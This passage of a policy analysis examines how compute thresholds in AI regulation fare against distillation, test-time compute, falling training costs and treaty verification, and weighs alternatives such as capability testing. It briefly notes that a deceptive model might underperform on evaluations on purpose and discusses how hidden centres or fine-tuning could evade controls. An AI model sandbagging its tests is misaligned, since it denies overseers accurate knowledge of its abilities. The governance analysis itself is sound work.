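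Ord first argues that developers could move their compute from training to answering. A model trained with compute well below the threshold would then perform like a much larger one.

The data give this limited support. Ruiloba Portilla grouped test runs by the number of tokens written and averaged the ten best scores in each group. On all four tests, scores rose with more tokens and then levelled off. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The ratio is

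1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14

so a tenfold saving in training compute cost 14 times as many tokens. (The article gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, which does not match its own token counts.) An earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson put the price at 10 to 100 times as much compute for answering.

At the same rate, making up for a thousandfold gap in training compute, from 10²⁷ down to 10²⁴, would take 14³, or about 2,700, times as many tokens. But scores level off, so the smaller model would probably never catch up.

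These numbers understate the appeal of the trade for two reasons. First, Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens, but each token takes less computation on a smaller model. If both models balance size and data in the usual way, the one trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third as many parameters, so fourteen times as many tokens take only about 4.5 times as much computation. Second, the analysis leaves out repeated attempts, which can make up for a low success rate whenever there is a way to check the answers.

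How far extra writing can make up for less training compute also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b and scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much as the smaller one from writing more, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on difficult tests, so extra writing seems least able to replace training on the tasks that would most worry regulators.

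Ord's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that a developer could let a model think for a long time, then train a new model of similar size on its best answers. The new model would give answers of that quality more quickly, and the developer could repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis tests at a given score falls about 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give very different rates. Developers also increasingly train smaller models on more text, which makes generating data cheaper. These trends make such a loop affordable, but they do not show that anyone is running one successfully. The EU counts the compute used to generate private training data, so this route would be at least partly visible.

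### Covering every model with the same ability

A compute threshold can still provide early warning if it misses later models that match the first one's abilities, but it can't ensure that equally capable models are covered equally. If an ability is dangerous enough to require safeguards in GPT-5, the same ability presumably requires them in a model trained with less compute six months later.

A fixed threshold gradually stops covering models that match earlier ones with less compute. GPT-5's estimated training compute is 6.6 times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ordinary developer could match GPT-5 while staying below that threshold after just over a year.

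Meanwhile, growing compute budgets push more models over the thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assume that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that developers use 30 to 40% of it to train models for release. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years. In 2023, for example, 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

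| Models released | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The forecast uses a list of notable models, so it probably misses some less prominent ones. It also includes models that no one will offer in Europe or the United States, so it doesn't directly predict how many models each law will cover. The trend is more certain than the totals. By 2028, many models above 10²⁵ FLOP will be ordinary for their time, and some below it will have abilities that were once found only above it.

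If the compute needed to match a given result falls sixfold a year, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²³ after two years, and to 10²³ after 2.6 years, to keep up. The EU's basic duties begin at 10²³, so full risk assessments would then apply to very small models that nobody considers dangerous.

Lowering the threshold catches many harmless models because developers differ in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in compute efficiency even within a single company. If an inefficient model needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a worrying ability, a model 41 times as efficient needs only 2.4 × 10²³. A threshold low enough to catch the efficient model would also catch every inefficient model trained with between 2.4 × 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, though none of them has the ability. DeepSeek's first large model from 2023, trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP,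 would be above such a threshold.

The problem is worse for models that build on someone else's work. A threshold low enough to cover training a student model on R1's reasoning traces, not counting the compute used to train its base model, would also apply to thousands of ordinary fine-tuning projects.

Better methods therefore give regulators reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it, as Heim and Koessler point out. A lower threshold would continue to cover models with a given ability as the compute needed to train them falls. A higher one would exempt the start-ups and universities that can now afford to train models near the old limit, and would leave regulators with fewer cases. Cheaper chips are a reason only to raise the threshold, since they let more developers reach it without changing what a model at the threshold can do. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues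 that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly.

Heim and Koessler also argue that efficiency improvements set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall. A given ability can become less dangerous as society adapts, for instance if defenders use the same models to find and fix security flaws. It can also become more dangerous if more people want to misuse it. A regulator that adjusted the threshold automatically based on compute figures would miss both changes.

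### Preventing dangerous models from being built

Some proposals would use compute limits to halt the development of more capable AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four such proposals from 2025, written by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban above, in FLOP | Licence or monitoring above, in FLOP |
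|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

MIRI's proposed ban starts at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3. R1's post-training used up to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which might have exceeded the proposal's separate limit for post-training.

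The limits are low because they are meant to prevent training, which is much easier to control than the use of a trained model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models fit into about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. During training, developers also save many versions across many machines, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted them all. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run it.

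Barnett, also at MIRI, argues that better training methods could make this kind of restraint impossible. He uses the published range of 3- to 60-fold annual falls in required compute. Suppose a dangerous ability first requires 10²⁶ FLOP, and a treaty bans training above 10²⁴. The ability would slip under the ban after

log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

at the slow rate, and after 1.1 years at the fast one. Governments could lower the limit again, but each reduction would bring more harmless work under control and require inspectors to find smaller facilities. In the extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and no compute limit would help.

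Barnett concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would also require limits on research into more capable AI, which he acknowledges would be hard to enforce. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and since relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, people might notice if they disappeared into a secret programme. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not admit foreign inspectors to classified laboratories. Interviews would also be of little use if AI systems did the research.

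Verification raises further objections. Koopmanschap and Barten divide it into three tasks: monitoring known computing centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden centres. As compute limits fall, they expect the search for hidden centres to fail first, because small centres look like ordinary buildings. Tracking new chips should remain feasible for longer, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Their analysis covers technical feasibility but not law, sovereignty or commercial secrets, any of which might stop a treaty sooner.

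Technology for monitoring chips is also immature. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to become widespread enough, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. That is longer than the 1.1 to 4.2 years in the example above. Until the meters are widespread enough, a treaty would have to depend on inspectors, cameras and the ability to switch centres off.

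Other objections concern the power such a system would create. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which generally supports using compute as a regulatory tool, warns that some approaches would centralise control over an increasingly important technology. It recommends limiting controls to the largest risks and acknowledges that progress in hardware and software will weaken many of them over time. Barnett's regime would be less restrictive because people could still use existing models, but it would require rival states to open sensitive sites to each other. He cites the inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties as a precedent, but governments understood what a nuclear missile could do much better than they understand what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

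If required compute falls sixfold a year, each tenfold reduction in the limit gains only about 1.3 years. Setting the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁷ therefore gains almost four years, and any further delay depends on research slowing. A treaty works much better against the first dangerous model than against models trained on its output. Training a student model on 4 billion tokens of R1's output takes less than a tenth of the compute of even MIRI's monitoring limit, so a ban on large training runs offers little protection once developers can train on a dangerous model's output.

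Barnett thinks governments that don't want a treaty now could still keep the option open. He recommends tracking existing chips, fitting new ones with tamper-resistant location checks, keeping chip production concentrated and requiring developers to report what their models can do. He admits that nobody knows when it will be too late. His case for acting early depends on how likely catastrophe seems, but a government with milder concerns might want the same information about chips and models.

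### Alternatives to a fixed number

A threshold could be tied to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. Regulators could plan for that workload, and the rule would work well for early warning.

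If the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run, one unusually large model can change it for every developer. If Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ and GPT-5 would be just above it. But an outside estimate puts GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷. If that estimate is right, the threshold would be 4 × 10²⁶ and GPT-5 would be far below it. Developers rarely publish these figures, so a regulator would need confidential reports to know its own threshold. A relative threshold is also worse than a fixed one at catching models that match earlier results with less compute. If the largest runs grow 4.1-fold a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed grows about 25-fold a year.

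Counting the teacher's compute would deal with distillation more directly. A student of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would inherit that total and come under the American rules. But a 32-billion-parameter student of R1 would still be below the European threshold, at 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP including its base model. The rule would also cover trivial cases. If a university group trained a model on 1,000 traces from GPT-5, the model would inherit 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the group would face the EU's strictest duties, however weak the model was. And a group that trains on the outputs of a closed model, or on web pages full of chatbot answers, cannot know how much compute to count.

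The rule makes more sense when one company owns both models. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and it knows how much compute each one took. When different companies own the teacher and the student, a regulator could add a condition that the student comes close to the teacher in ability, as New York's original clause did. The regulator would then need test results as well as a compute total.

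Of these options, only tests of ability address equal coverage directly, because they apply to a model however its developer made it. They are also expensive and easy to get wrong. Heim and Koessler list the main problems. Small changes in a question can greatly change the answer. A failed test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt or further training might reveal it. A developer could make its model underperform on purpose, or a deceptive model might do so itself. Testing also can't begin until a model exists, which is too late for rules about how a developer should protect its training run.

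Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods, is meant to combine the two measures. The result depends on the test chosen, and outsiders rarely have the information to calculate it. Heim and Koessler think companies can use it internally but advise regulators against using it for now.

They prefer to use compute to choose which models to test, and test results to decide which duties apply. This would still miss copies trained with little compute, unless someone also tests models below the threshold. Public institutes already test some models without knowing their training compute, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. Testing every strong open-weight model this way would cost far less than imposing full duties on every developer above 10²³ FLOP. The EU could act on the results by using its power to designate models.

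Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations instead of models. A rule for companies that spend billions on AI would avoid most arguments about which FLOP to count. It would also cover the experiments that led to a new ability, and it would have applied to OpenAI however much compute GPT-5's final training run used. But a large company may train nothing dangerous, and a smaller one can train or distil a strong model for a few million dollars. Spending rules therefore help governments monitor the leading companies, but they cover followers even less well than compute thresholds do.

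Governments could also regulate how people use models after release. Ansari's *Beyond Training* reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict use, and finds that 15 rely on technology that major providers already run commercially. None is adequate against a capable state that operates the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove restrictions built into the model. Such controls work best for closed models, because someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately can avoid most of them.

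The remaining option is to accept that copies will come and use the time before they do. If a regulator learns of a new hacking ability when the leader first has it, software companies have perhaps six to eight months to find and fix the flaws it exposes before open models catch up. A fix helps only if it reaches users in time, as GLM-5.3's attacks on unpatched Firefox flaws showed. This approach doesn't require an estimate of the follower's compute, but the leader must report early and give defenders access before the public. It suits cyber security better than dangers such as biological weapons, where half a year is probably too short to develop and distribute a defence.
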